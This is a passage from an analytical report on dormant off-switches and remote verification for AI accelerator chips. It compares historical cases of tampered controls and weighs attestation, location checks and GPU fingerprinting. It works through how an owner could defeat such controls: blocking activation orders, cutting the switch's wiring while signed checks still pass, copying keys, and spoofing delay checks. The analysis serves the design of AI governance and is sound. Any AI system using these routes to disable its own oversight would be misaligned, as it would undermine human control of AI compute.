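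The redundancy helps only if the blocks do not all fail for the same reason. If they are copies of one circuit, a logical error in that circuit affects every block on every chip, and an owner can exploit it without marking the silicon. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Each block of this type stores 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must include the 50 that the nonce selects. After 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2²⁵ (33.6 million) combinations would take about a year at one attempt per second. A dormant version would not reveal any bits before activation, but the owner would have physical access to the chip storing them throughout that period.

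The off-switch is an untested design. Petrie's paper reports no chip or prototype that contains it, and Ansari classes hardware off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari doubts that three protections would fit into such small blocks: cryptography whose timing reveals nothing, detectors for deliberately induced errors, and random masking of internal values.

The published budget looks tight, since checking signatures alone takes about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors, but blocks three times as large would still need only 1.5% of the H100's transistors. They would also use more power and take more work to design. Constant timing and masking mainly stop secrets from leaking, and Petrie's main block contains a public key but no secrets. Ansari's objection is therefore strongest for the error detectors and for the variants that store secrets.

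### Why the allowance should start at zero

Petrie's chip does nothing useful until it receives a licence, whereas a dormant version would run until someone ordered it to stop. To use Petrie's chip without permission, an owner has to make the blocks behave as if they had a valid licence, because breaking them or cutting off their messages leaves the chip stopped. With a dormant version, a broken circuit or a lost message can keep the chip running after the order is sent.

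The difference is greatest for anything that all the blocks share, such as the line that carries an order to them. Suppose an owner has a chance h of disabling the shared line and, separately, a chance p of defeating each of n blocks. If the owner has to defeat all the blocks, the chance of defeating a default-on feature is

h + (1 − h) × pⁿ

If h = 0.2, p = 0.999 and n = 10,000, then pⁿ is about 0.00005 and the total is almost exactly 20%. These numbers are illustrative and favour the attacker on each block. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared line, and adding more blocks would not reduce that part. In Petrie's version, disabling the line stops the chip, so only the 0.005% remains. A design flaw common to all the blocks would still defeat either version.

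The chip that Ma and Forzani propose is also on by default and slows down only when triggered. Software cannot reach the throttling circuits, and once the chip has validated a trigger, it switches to the slower mode in a single clock cycle. These are good defences against an AI system running on the chip, but they don't help if the owner has already cut the trigger's route.

Starting at zero has drawbacks. A lost message or a faulty block can stop legitimate work, and the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off. If someone destroyed every copy of the authority's signing key, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, and encrypted backups of the key in several places. With a default-on feature, if the authority lost its key, the chips would keep running and nobody could ever activate the feature.

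### Keys

Someone who copies a chip's private key can make false attestations in its name. A licensing scheme also depends on each chip having an identity number that the owner can't change. Otherwise, as Petrie points out, an owner could use one licence on thousands of chips.

Another weak point in a dormant feature is the authority's public key, which the chip uses to verify orders. If an owner could replace that key, the chip would reject the authority's real order as a forgery, even if the rest of the feature were intact. The only trace would be the wrong key in the chip's memory.

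Hardwiring the key makes such a replacement very difficult, but it also prevents the authority from replacing the key. This matters more the longer the feature sits idle. If someone stole the matching private key in year 3, or found a way to break the signature method, the chips would still trust the old key in year 5. Ansari cites a similar problem with cryptography built into hardware, where retiring an outdated method means replacing the hardware. Petrie proposes limiting the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys and using several signature methods, some resistant to quantum computers.

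A thief who obtained the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences under Petrie's scheme and bypass the off-switch. With a dormant switch, the thief could send false stop orders. An owner with the key could also test a tampering method by sending a validly signed order to a spare chip, which would remove much of the uncertainty that might otherwise deter early tampering. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that stealing one key would not be enough.

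### The path of the order

A command to activate the feature may have to pass through the site's network, the server's processor and a controller on the chip. An owner who blocks the command where it enters the site can keep the feature dormant across a whole data centre without altering any chips. An inspector who later examined the chips would find working features that had never received the command.

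Petrie treats everything outside the security blocks as untrusted, which is safe when a missing licence stops the chip. Nonces and licences can travel by any route, including satellite or a storage device carried to the site. Owners of isolated data centres may still object, because even the roughly 10 kB of nonces could conceal stolen data. For his earlier firmware design, Petrie suggested that regulators ask for proof of use before issuing more licences, because he worried that owners would save them up to get through a halt in approvals.

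Isolation can also be a deliberate safeguard for the owner. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping separate monitoring devices off the internet, partly to assure the owner that the inspecting side can't easily send a message to many of them at once, which could be a means of sabotage. An activation order is such a message, so the same safeguard on a default-on switch would remove the authority's quickest way to use it.

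As one alternative, Ma and Forzani discuss detecting dangerous behaviour on the chip itself, which would require no outside message. This depends on progress in understanding what happens inside AI models. It would also move the decision from the authority to the chip, so the feature would no longer wait for an order.

### Unsolved problems in chip security

Most of the defences above assume that chipmakers can build secure hardware. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their paper, subtitled "Six Layers of Verification", and concluded that the relevant security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed when it came out.

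They describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and roots of trust. Design practices are part of the problem. The academics they interviewed said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that leading AI chips lack a region devoted entirely to security.

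Baker and colleagues regard the other difficulties as inherent in high-performance chips. Security measures often slow a chip down or delay its release, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed first. In an agreement between rival states, the inspecting side may not trust the chip's designer, manufacturer or operators. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions, including open, heavily tested designs for the security parts, and they acknowledge that existing mechanisms might be good enough.

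Baker and colleagues mainly discuss verification, but the difficulty of repair matters at least as much for a dormant off-switch. Outsiders have plenty of time to find a flaw during five idle years, and an owner who dislikes the feature has no reason to install a fix. They see separate monitoring devices as a way to avoid the trade-off between speed and security. A separate device would also be cheaper to replace than an accelerator if someone found a flaw in it. However, the owner can detach an off-switch on a separate device, like any other board part, more easily than a circuit on the die.

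CNAS (2024) favours improving the hardware in stages. Tamper-evident devices would be a next step where occasional inspections are possible, and later generations would come closer to being tamper-proof. Under such a plan, an activation order would go out to several generations of chips at once, each with a different weakest point. The oldest chips would have the least protection, and their owners would have had the most time to tamper with them.

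## What happened to earlier built-in controls that owners could reach?

Other products have had built-in controls that their owners could reach, and six cases offer enough detail to compare with a dormant off-switch: diesel emission controls, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, the Clipper encryption chip, car airbags, a wiretapping function in Greek telephone exchanges, and the maker's remote access to Chinese-made buses in Norway. Most became well known because something went wrong. Journalists and investigators would rarely look into a control that sat in a product for ten years and then worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases.

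The emission controls and the mining limit were active from the day of sale. An owner who feels a restriction every day has a reason to remove it and finds out immediately whether the removal worked. In the other four cases, the function, or its most important part, was idle.

### Controls that were already active

Modern diesel pickup trucks have filters, catalysts and engine software that reduce exhaust pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that people had removed these controls from more than 550,000 of the heavier pickups in about a decade, or roughly 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) described the report as apparently the first attempt in any country to quantify such tampering, so it had gone on for at least ten years before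 anyone estimated its extent.

EPA arrived at its figure of more than half a million trucks by counting sales of the software that a truck needs to run without its emission controls, not by inspecting trucks. It assumed one truck per sale because sellers typically lock each copy to a single vehicle. Sales records accounted for 352,109 trucks. The agency extrapolated the other 205,000 or so, about 37% of the total, from distributors' records that it judged incomplete. It had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew about, and it left out milder kinds of tampering. EPA says that the result is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. Treating 15% as a forecast for AI chips would be a mistake.

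These trucks had an onboard diagnostic system that monitored the emission equipment and turned on a warning light when something needed repair. The replacement software kept that system from reporting faults, so a truck could run without its filters and catalysts and show no warning. Exhaust tests could still reveal the problem because they measured emissions directly and didn't rely on the software the owner had replaced. In EPA's tests, trucks without their controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide.

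The trucks also show that tampering gets easier when someone sells the method. The agency counted 45 product lines from 28 companies, and few buyers are likely to have needed to understand how the software worked. An individual faced a civil penalty of up to $4,819. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, to pick a figure for illustration, the expected penalty would be at most about $48. Federal enforcement concentrated on the suppliers, and by late 2020 the agency had resolved more than 70 cases involving over a million devices. It also used the suppliers' records to learn the scale of the problem. An authority worried about AI chips might likewise learn more from sellers of tampering tools than from the chips, if such sellers existed and kept records.

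Truck emission controls are a weaker comparison on motive and timing. The equipment costs money to maintain, and some owners wanted more power or better fuel economy, so they benefited as soon as they removed it. About half of the removals happened by the time the truck was three years old, and more than 85% by the time it was eight. A dormant off-switch has no downside for its owner until an order comes, so these ages are little help in predicting when a chip owner would act.

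Nvidia's mining limit is technically a much closer precedent for AI chip governance features, since it was signed software for the company's own GPUs. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February 2021 that the drivers (the software a computer uses to operate the card) for a new graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, who were struggling to buy them. The card launched on 25 February, and by 16 March Nvidia had accidentally released a driver that lifted much of the limit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

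The RTX 3060 accepts only drivers with a valid signature, and it accepted the one mistakenly released without the mining limit because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. Smith notes that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, so miners could not have escaped it by going back to an older version. The mistaken release gave them a version without the limit to go back to. Petrie noted much the same weakness in rollback protection. The harm was smaller than it could have been because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of its other checks still worked.

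Deliberate attacks on the limit took longer. Nvidia extended it to more of its cards in May 2021, and a year later The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported that NiceHash, a mining software company, claimed to have removed it completely on some cards. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported later that month that the company said it had restored all or 90% of the mining speed on every card in the series. NiceHash had a product to promote, but any miner could test its claims by checking the mining speed.

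Nvidia could have used the same reading to check whether the limit still worked on a given card. Two hardware news sites had confirmed the faulty driver this way. With a dormant off-switch, neither side has such a measurement, so the owner might need longer than NiceHash did. An off-switch in the silicon would also be harder to attack than a limit in a driver. But NiceHash needed only about a year, and the owner in the opening example has five years.

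### Controls that were waiting

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a warning against kill switches. The US government announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to give people strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how it worked. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of every encrypted call, the chip sent an extra field containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the chip's secret key. Investigators with a warrant could intercept the field, use the serial number to request the two halves of the chip's key, and recover the key for the call. This access went unused unless someone tapped the line.

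The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid field, so that users could not leave the field out. But the chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it couldn't confirm that investigators would be able to recover anything. It could check only that a 16-bit value in the field matched the rest of the call's data. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that a device could produce fields that passed this check but were useless to investigators. A 16-bit value has only 65,536 possibilities, which he calls a very low barrier even for 1993.

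NIST, the US government's standards institute, replied on 2 June 1994 in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It said government researchers had known and accepted that users could defeat the access feature if they took enough trouble. It cited Blaze's estimate that the method could delay the start of a call by 28 minutes, and added that anyone determined to avoid wiretaps would probably choose something simpler, such as a different device or a second layer of encryption.

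That reply was reasonable about the particular flaw, but it conceded a larger weakness. If a user encrypted a message before giving it to the Clipper device, the chip would still send a genuine field, but investigators who recovered the right key would find only more encrypted text. A longer check value would have blocked Blaze's method but not this one. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an intact off-switch that no longer sits in the path of the computation.

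Clipper was never in use long enough for anyone to observe how owners treated it. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product with it, and Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw. Software could by then encrypt at almost no extra cost, whereas Clipper required special hardware, and many people distrusted a government database of keys. Buyers of AI accelerators have no substitute that cheap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the US chip-tracking bill, argues that the Clipper comparison fails for location checks because they need no new hardware, they cannot read the owner's data, and companies would run them openly. The comparison is fairer for an off-switch, which cannot read data either but would need new hardware if built into the silicon, and whose openness would depend on who held the keys.

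Blaze found the flaw about a year after the announcement, using a sample device that the National Security Agency had given him along with permission to publish. Researchers could test a dormant feature on the same terms before the chips go on sale.

The Greek telephone case is closer to a dormant feature in one respect, because the function was installed before anyone there had a use for it. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded its telephone exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, to software that included a function for copying calls to the police. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators use to enter and track court orders, so the function sat unused until August 2004. Unknown intruders then modified the software and used the function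 to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, until March 2005.

It is unclear who at Vodafone knew about the function. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) reports Vodafone's claim that it did not know and that Ericsson had never told its top managers in Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis cite a letter that Ericsson sent with the upgrade, which mentioned the function. Both accounts could be true if the letter reached only technical staff. In either case, nobody seems to have been responsible for monitoring the function while it was idle.

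Several checks should have caught the intruders. An operator can normally compare the taps running in an exchange with the court orders in the tracking program, but Vodafone did not have that program. Technicians could also list the software running on an exchange, or calculate a short code from each part and compare it with the code for the approved version. Both of these software checks, like the diesel diagnostics, ran on the system they were checking. The intruders had changed 29 of about 1,760 parts, and the altered software apparently hid itself from the list. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it falsified the codes too.

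The intruders exposed the tapping by mistake when they updated their software on 24 January 2005. The update interfered with the forwarding of text messages, and the undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report. Ericsson's investigators then found the tapped numbers in copies of its memory that the exchange had saved at regular intervals. Older copies showed when the tapping had been active. A series of saved records could be equally valuable for a dormant chip, because a single inspection in year 5 may show that someone has altered the feature but not when they did it.

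Much of the other evidence disappeared. The exchanges kept transaction logs for only five days, a later upgrade erased access records, and Vodafone destroyed visitor books when their six-month retention period ended. These losses may not have been a cover-up, but investigators still do not know who was behind the tampering. An authority that expects to investigate after a feature has been dormant for five years can't rely on records the owner keeps for ordinary business reasons.

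The Greek intruders switched on an idle function and had to keep using it, which gave it repeated chances to cause a visible fault. Someone who disables an AI chip's off-switch can do it once and leave it alone. The intruders also had to hide from both the operator and the manufacturer, whereas an owner who tampers with a chip controls the building, the staff and the logs.

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, checked its buses for remote access before anyone had misused it. According to Fortune (2025), it tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch bus from VDL in underground mines to shut out external signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, so "in theory" it could stop the bus. The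 Dutch bus could not receive software over the air.

Yutong disputes this. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it updates a bus only with the operator's explicit approval, and that updates do not affect the vehicle's controls. Ruter has not claimed that Yutong designed a kill switch or ever tried to stop a bus. The access was in regular use for updates and diagnostics, and only its potential use to stop a bus was dormant.

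The Yutong bus was easy to isolate because all outside contact with its critical systems passed through a single connection. Ruter began adding equipment to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. It did so openly, for security, and left the bus's own systems in place. A chip owner could delay an activation order in the same way, with equally good motives. Ruter also expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure, and wants protections in place before then. Similar integration in chips would help the authority behind an off-switch, because owners would find it harder to isolate the chip. Because the Yutong bus was new, the test can't show what happens to a remote connection after several idle years.

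Airbags stay idle longer than any of these and have to work the first time. The owner nearly always wants them to work, so the danger comes from other people in the supply chain. In January 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warned that replacement inflators from a Chinese company known as DTN had ruptured in 10 crashes, killing eight drivers. In every case someone had fitted the inflator after an earlier crash. NHTSA banned the inflators on 29 April (Shepardson, 2026, *US bans Chinese air bag components tied to 10 crash deaths*). Deaths continued, and NHTSA's *What to Know* lists a fatal crash in Dallas on 27 August.

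*Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the total had reached 11 deaths and three severe injuries by September. Callahan also relays the regulator's warning that a recall search by vehicle number may not reveal these parts. The number identifies the car as it left the factory and stays the same when a repair shop changes the car. An authority that relied on a list of chips sold with a working off-switch would likewise miss any later changes to those chips.

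A car's warning light signals electrical faults in the airbag system, but an electrical test can't show how the explosive charge in an inflator will burn. A dangerous substitute with the right wiring could presumably pass. Oman Observer's *US issues urgent safety warning after drivers killed in faulty airbags* gives the regulator's estimate that about 10,000 inflators were under investigation. An inflator goes off only in a crash, so owners who haven't crashed may have no sign that anything is wrong. The label identifies the manufacturer, but someone has to open the steering wheel to read it.

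### Which checks tested presence, and which tested effect

The table leaves out the court-order comparison in Greece, because Vodafone lacked the program for it.

| Control | State | Routine check | What the check could establish | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel emission controls | Active | Onboard diagnostics | Presence and working order, if the software was honest | Sales records and exhaust tests |
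| Nvidia's mining limit | Active | Signature on the driver | Who had made the software | Measured mining speed |
| Clipper's access field | Sent with every call, used only in wiretaps | 16-bit check value | Presence of a consistent field | Experiments by an outside researcher |
| Greek wiretap function | Idle | Software lists and comparison codes | Integrity, if the exchange was honest | Lost text messages, then saved copies of memory |
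| Yutong's remote access | In use for updates, never known to have stopped a bus | None reported | Nothing | An isolated test by the operator |
| Replacement airbag inflators | Idle | Electrical test and recall search | Working wiring, and the factory's original parts | Ruptures in crashes |

None of the routine checks tested whether a control worked. Measurements of exhaust and mining speed did, and both were easy to obtain because the controls were already restricting something. Idle controls are harder to test. Clipper's agencies could have tried to recover the keys for a sample of ordinary calls, but that would have meant intercepting people without a warrant. Testing an airbag by firing it uses it up. An off-switch is easier to test than either because an authority could in principle stop a chip for a minute and restart it without destroying anything or reading anyone's data.

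Integrity checks were less reliable than they looked when the suspect equipment reported on itself. The diesel diagnostics and the Greek exchanges both failed in this way, and in each case the useful evidence came from a source the tamperer had not altered. Nvidia's signature check failed differently, because the driver it correctly identified as genuine lacked part of the limit.

None of the six cases shows a control that an unwilling owner left intact for years and that then worked on command. The emissions case is somewhat more encouraging than the removals suggest, because about 85% of the certified trucks had no known removal in EPA's count, and EPA credits emission controls with steep reductions in pollution overall. But those controls were already active, and EPA did not inspect the trucks without a known removal.

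The best example of an idle control that lasted is the original airbag in the cars that later received DTN parts. Those cars needed replacements because their first airbags had apparently deployed in an earlier crash, after sitting idle for anywhere from days to a few years. This is a selected sample too, since a car whose airbag failed to deploy would not have needed a new one. The owners also had good reason to leave the airbags alone, and that condition is the least likely to hold for a dormant off-switch.

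## What can a chip prove from a distance while the feature stays off?

The diesel trucks and the Greek telephone exchanges reported on themselves, and the people who tampered with them could falsify the reports. A remote check on an AI chip has the same weakness, because the chip sits in the owner's building and the verifier sees only the messages it sends. Cryptography makes those messages much harder to falsify, but it doesn't protect anything the messages don't cover.

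A verifier would want to establish all five properties defined earlier for a dormant off-switch: presence (the switch is in the chip), integrity (it matches the approved design), effect (it could still stop the computation), reachability (a genuine order would reach it) and coverage (the checks include every chip that should have one).

A chip can pass some of these and fail others. Imagine an off-switch that holds a private key and controls the accelerator's arithmetic units, the circuits that multiply and add. In year 2 the owner breaks the connection between the switch and those units and changes nothing else. The switch still has power and its key, so it answers every query the verifier sends. In year 5 the activation order arrives. The switch checks the signature, accepts the order and returns a signed confirmation that the chip has stopped, but the chip is still computing.

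With monthly presence checks, this chip would have passed about 36 in a row. Reachability and coverage were also intact, since the order reached the switch and the chip was on the authority's list. Integrity and effect both failed in year 2. Only a check of the wiring would have found the integrity failure, and the effect failure could not have been detected from the messages, even after the order.

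### Signed reports about software

Remote attestation, the chip's signed statement about its software, usually starts with measured boot. Where secure boot refuses unsigned software, measured boot keeps a record of whatever loads. Before each piece of software runs, the previous piece calculates its hash, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The chip then combines the hash with a running value, in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

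new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece)

H is the hash function. If altered firmware loads at the second step, the final value is wrong, and later software can't repair it, because nobody knows a practical way to find inputs that make a good hash function produce a chosen result. The chip signs the final value with its private key, and the verifier compares it with what approved software should produce. The chip normally sends the individual hashes as well, because the number of acceptable final values grows quickly. Five pieces of software with six approved versions each could give 7,776 correct values.

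Measured boot is a good way to detect swapped firmware. If the dormant feature is itself firmware, a correct measurement is strong evidence that the feature loaded, provided that nobody has tampered with the first code in the boot chain, which no earlier code measures. The measurements also date from startup, so a server that has run for eight months will sign eight-month-old measurements, which may not reflect later changes to the running software.

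Attestation can't check a feature built into circuitry the way it checks code. Code is data, which the chip can read and hash, but the chip has no comparable way to read its own wiring. In the thought experiment, the owner changed a connection and left the firmware alone, so every statement in the signed report would be true despite the tampering. Baker and colleagues list checking a chip's layout against its written design as an unsolved research problem, and even that check begins with a scan of the chip, which requires physical access.

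### A fresh question each time

An owner could record a good report in year 1 and resend it every month. To prevent this, the verifier includes a new random number in each request, like the nonce in Petrie's licences, and the chip has to sign that number along with its measurements.

A correct answer shows that whatever holds the chip's key replied to this request. If the key is inside the off-switch and has never left it, the answer is evidence that the off-switch is present. It is also some evidence that messages can reach the off-switch, because this one did. The random number shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurements may still be old.

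An owner might let the routine questions through and block only the shutdown order. The authority could make this harder by encrypting both so that only the switch can distinguish them. The owner would then have to block every message to be sure of blocking the order, and the authority could notice the missing answers at the next check. The authority would need to send the orders to all chips at almost the same time, since an owner who saw the first machines stop could disconnect the rest. This arrangement is inferred from how challenges work, and no published off-switch design includes it.

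The disconnected switch passes all of these checks. A verifier could use a harder test that the chip can pass only if the switch controls the arithmetic units, but the switch would have to restrict something during the test, if only for a moment.

### Where the answer came from

An owner could forward the verifier's question to a chip in another country and send back the reply. Delay-based location checks limit this by timing the exchange. A server in a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. If v is the signal's speed, t the total time and p the shortest time in which the chip can sign, the distance to the chip is at most

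v × (t − p) / 2

Suppose 10 milliseconds of the round trip remain after subtracting the signing time. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit falls to 1,000 km if the verifier can assume the message went by fibre. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying an answer, but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

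*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods at about 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for satellite positioning. IAPS still prefers them, because falsifying a GPS position can cost as little as $200. A verifier who only needs to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country can also tolerate a large error. Estimating distance from typical internet delays instead of the speed of light improves precision, but the owner could exploit this method by using a private fibre link. The link avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a distant chip could look closer than it is.

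IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or under a dollar per chip across a million chips. More recent work also favours the method on cost. Jacob Feldgoise, one of three researchers behind *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained its findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team required a location check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the methods they reviewed, only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer location from nearby networks all fell short on security.

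The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. But Feldgoise says that delay-based checks have "serious limitations", and CSET's *export controls* page concludes that the most effective approach would probably add a small number of physical inspections.

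That ranking is for finding chips that have moved. An owner can disable an off-switch without moving the chip, so the chip could pass a location check every week for five years while the switch didn't work. Inspection might well rank above location checks for finding disabled switches, since an inspector at least has a chance of finding the damage.

An authority can also learn little about a chip's use from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. This matters for an activation order, because an authority that wanted to stop one developer's training run would need to know whose work was on the chips as well as which country they were in. The article goes too far, though, in calling real-time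 tracking infeasible at scale, given what IAPS and CSET found about coarse checks.

### What usage data adds

Data centres already collect telemetry, routine measurements of how their equipment is running. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool gathers a GPU's power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register. The chip signs the data with a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into every data-centre GPU during manufacture.

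Such data could show that someone had swapped a chip or rearranged a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that verified information about how many accelerators a site has connected together would help an authority decide which sites an order should cover. But a chip with a broken switch draws the same power and produces the same heat as one whose switch is dormant. Telemetry could reveal a broken switch only after an order, when a chip that should have stopped might still be drawing hundreds of watts. Even then, a reading from a meter that the owner couldn't alter would be more convincing than one from the chip itself.

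Unsigned telemetry is weaker evidence. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's export-controlled B300 GPUs through monitoring software that data-centre operators had left open to the internet at addresses that appeared to be in China. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the software disclosed exact model names and unique device identifiers to anyone who queried it. Lava warned that the addresses did not establish where the hardware was, because an operator can route traffic through another country. Tom's Hardware adds that Lava could not say where the chips were in the network of China Telecom, the state-owned carrier.

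The same search found more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide, and nearly 60% of them, about 7,000, showed no activity when Lava looked. Lava cautioned that this snapshot does not represent the industry, but it is still a reason not to treat a chip as suspicious just because it is idle.

### If someone copies the key

The signed methods all depend on the chip's private key staying in the chip. Researchers have published laboratory extractions of secrets from other chips, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites such work as a reason to think an owner could extract a GPU's key too. The paper also notes that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Compute system, which supplies the attestation keys, to resist advanced physical attacks.

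An ordinary computer with a copy of the key can sign a valid report that includes the random number. The owner could then remove the switch and let the computer answer in its place. A verifier might notice one identity answering from two places, but an owner could avoid this by using each copied key only once.

Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by its physical characteristics instead. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the small differences affect their timing. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used this variation to distinguish the GPUs in PCs and phones through a web browser, and presented the technique as a threat to privacy. Verification would use the same variation with the chip owners' knowledge.

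In Tee and Happel's test, the GPU's computing cores race to add one to a shared counter over many rounds. The order in which they reach it depends partly on the individual chip, and the recorded results form the chip's fingerprint. The verifier supplies a starting number, called a seed, which determines which threads (parallel strands of the program) take part in each round and how long they wait. Each seed therefore gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, a trusted party records its fingerprints for a set of seeds. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of those seeds and compares the resulting fingerprint with the record.

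One experiment tested whether a GPU could be identified by comparing later runs with an earlier record. It used 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with ten runs for each of two seeds per GPU, or 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the earlier record and two as later checks, which were matched to the closest record. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two checks raised this to 100%.

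These results are promising, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the 100% figure extends down to 98.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong answers among 100,000 chips, and a larger population would contain more near-duplicates than a group of 24. A real verifier's task would be easier in one respect, because it would only have to check whether a chip is chip 7, not identify it among 100,000. But it would have to decide how large a mismatch to accept, and if it set the limit too strictly, it would accuse honest owners.

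Age could be a bigger problem for a feature that stays dormant for five years. Tee and Happel say researchers still have to establish whether the fingerprints remain stable over a GPU's life, after transport or time without power, and at different temperatures. *DRAWNAPART* reports that its fingerprints withstood changing conditions, but it used a different technique. If fingerprints drift, an honest owner's old chip might fail the check. Tee and Happel suggest modelling the drift or recording fingerprints under various conditions.

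The verifier also needs many seeds, because it should use each one only once. Weekly checks for five years would require 260 seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, measuring each chip before sale would take about an hour and forty minutes. The seeds must also be unpredictable and come from a very large range. An owner who ran the test continuously for five years could collect about 54 million answers, a negligible fraction of the possibilities if the seed is a 64-bit number.

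Using the same test to establish location is harder, because it takes 2.9 seconds and a small speedup could hide a large distance. An owner who found a way to run it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 km each way in fibre. The paper reports no measurement of how much the running time varies. The test's security is also unproven, since an owner who could simulate a particular GPU quickly enough could pass the test without having it. Tee and Happel propose developing many different fingerprint tests and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had beaten the known tests could not be sure of beating the reserved ones.

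A fingerprint would stop an ordinary computer with a copied key from impersonating the chip, but it would not expose the disconnected switch. The key is evidence about the switch and the fingerprint about the computing cores, so neither check tests the connection between them, which the owner cut. If the data in the fingerprint test had to pass through the security blocks, as it might in a design like Petrie's, bypassing them would probably change the timing. Nobody has tried this, and the test could miss a block that still passes data but cannot stop it.

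### The five methods compared

The entries for dormant features are inferences from how each method works. They assume that nobody has copied the chip's key, except in the last row, where the key doesn't matter.

| Method | Presence | Integrity | Effect | Reachability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured boot with signed attestation | Yes for firmware, indirect for a circuit | Code at startup, not wiring | No | No | Only chips that report |
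| Fresh challenge, with the key in the switch | Yes | No | No | A message got in this time | Only chips that answer |
| Delay-based location check | No | No | No | A message got in this time | Roughly where answering chips are |
| Signed telemetry | No | May show swapped parts | Not before an order | Reports get out, but orders may not get in | Only chips that report |
| Manufacturing fingerprint | The chip, not the switch | Unproven | No | A message got in this time | Could stop one chip from posing as several |

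An owner would find it difficult to pass all five checks with a fake chip, so together they are good evidence that the registered chip exists, runs approved firmware and is roughly where it should be. Adding more checks of this kind would not show whether the feature will take effect when activated. The chip with the disconnected switch passes all five because it is genuine and its responses are accurate.

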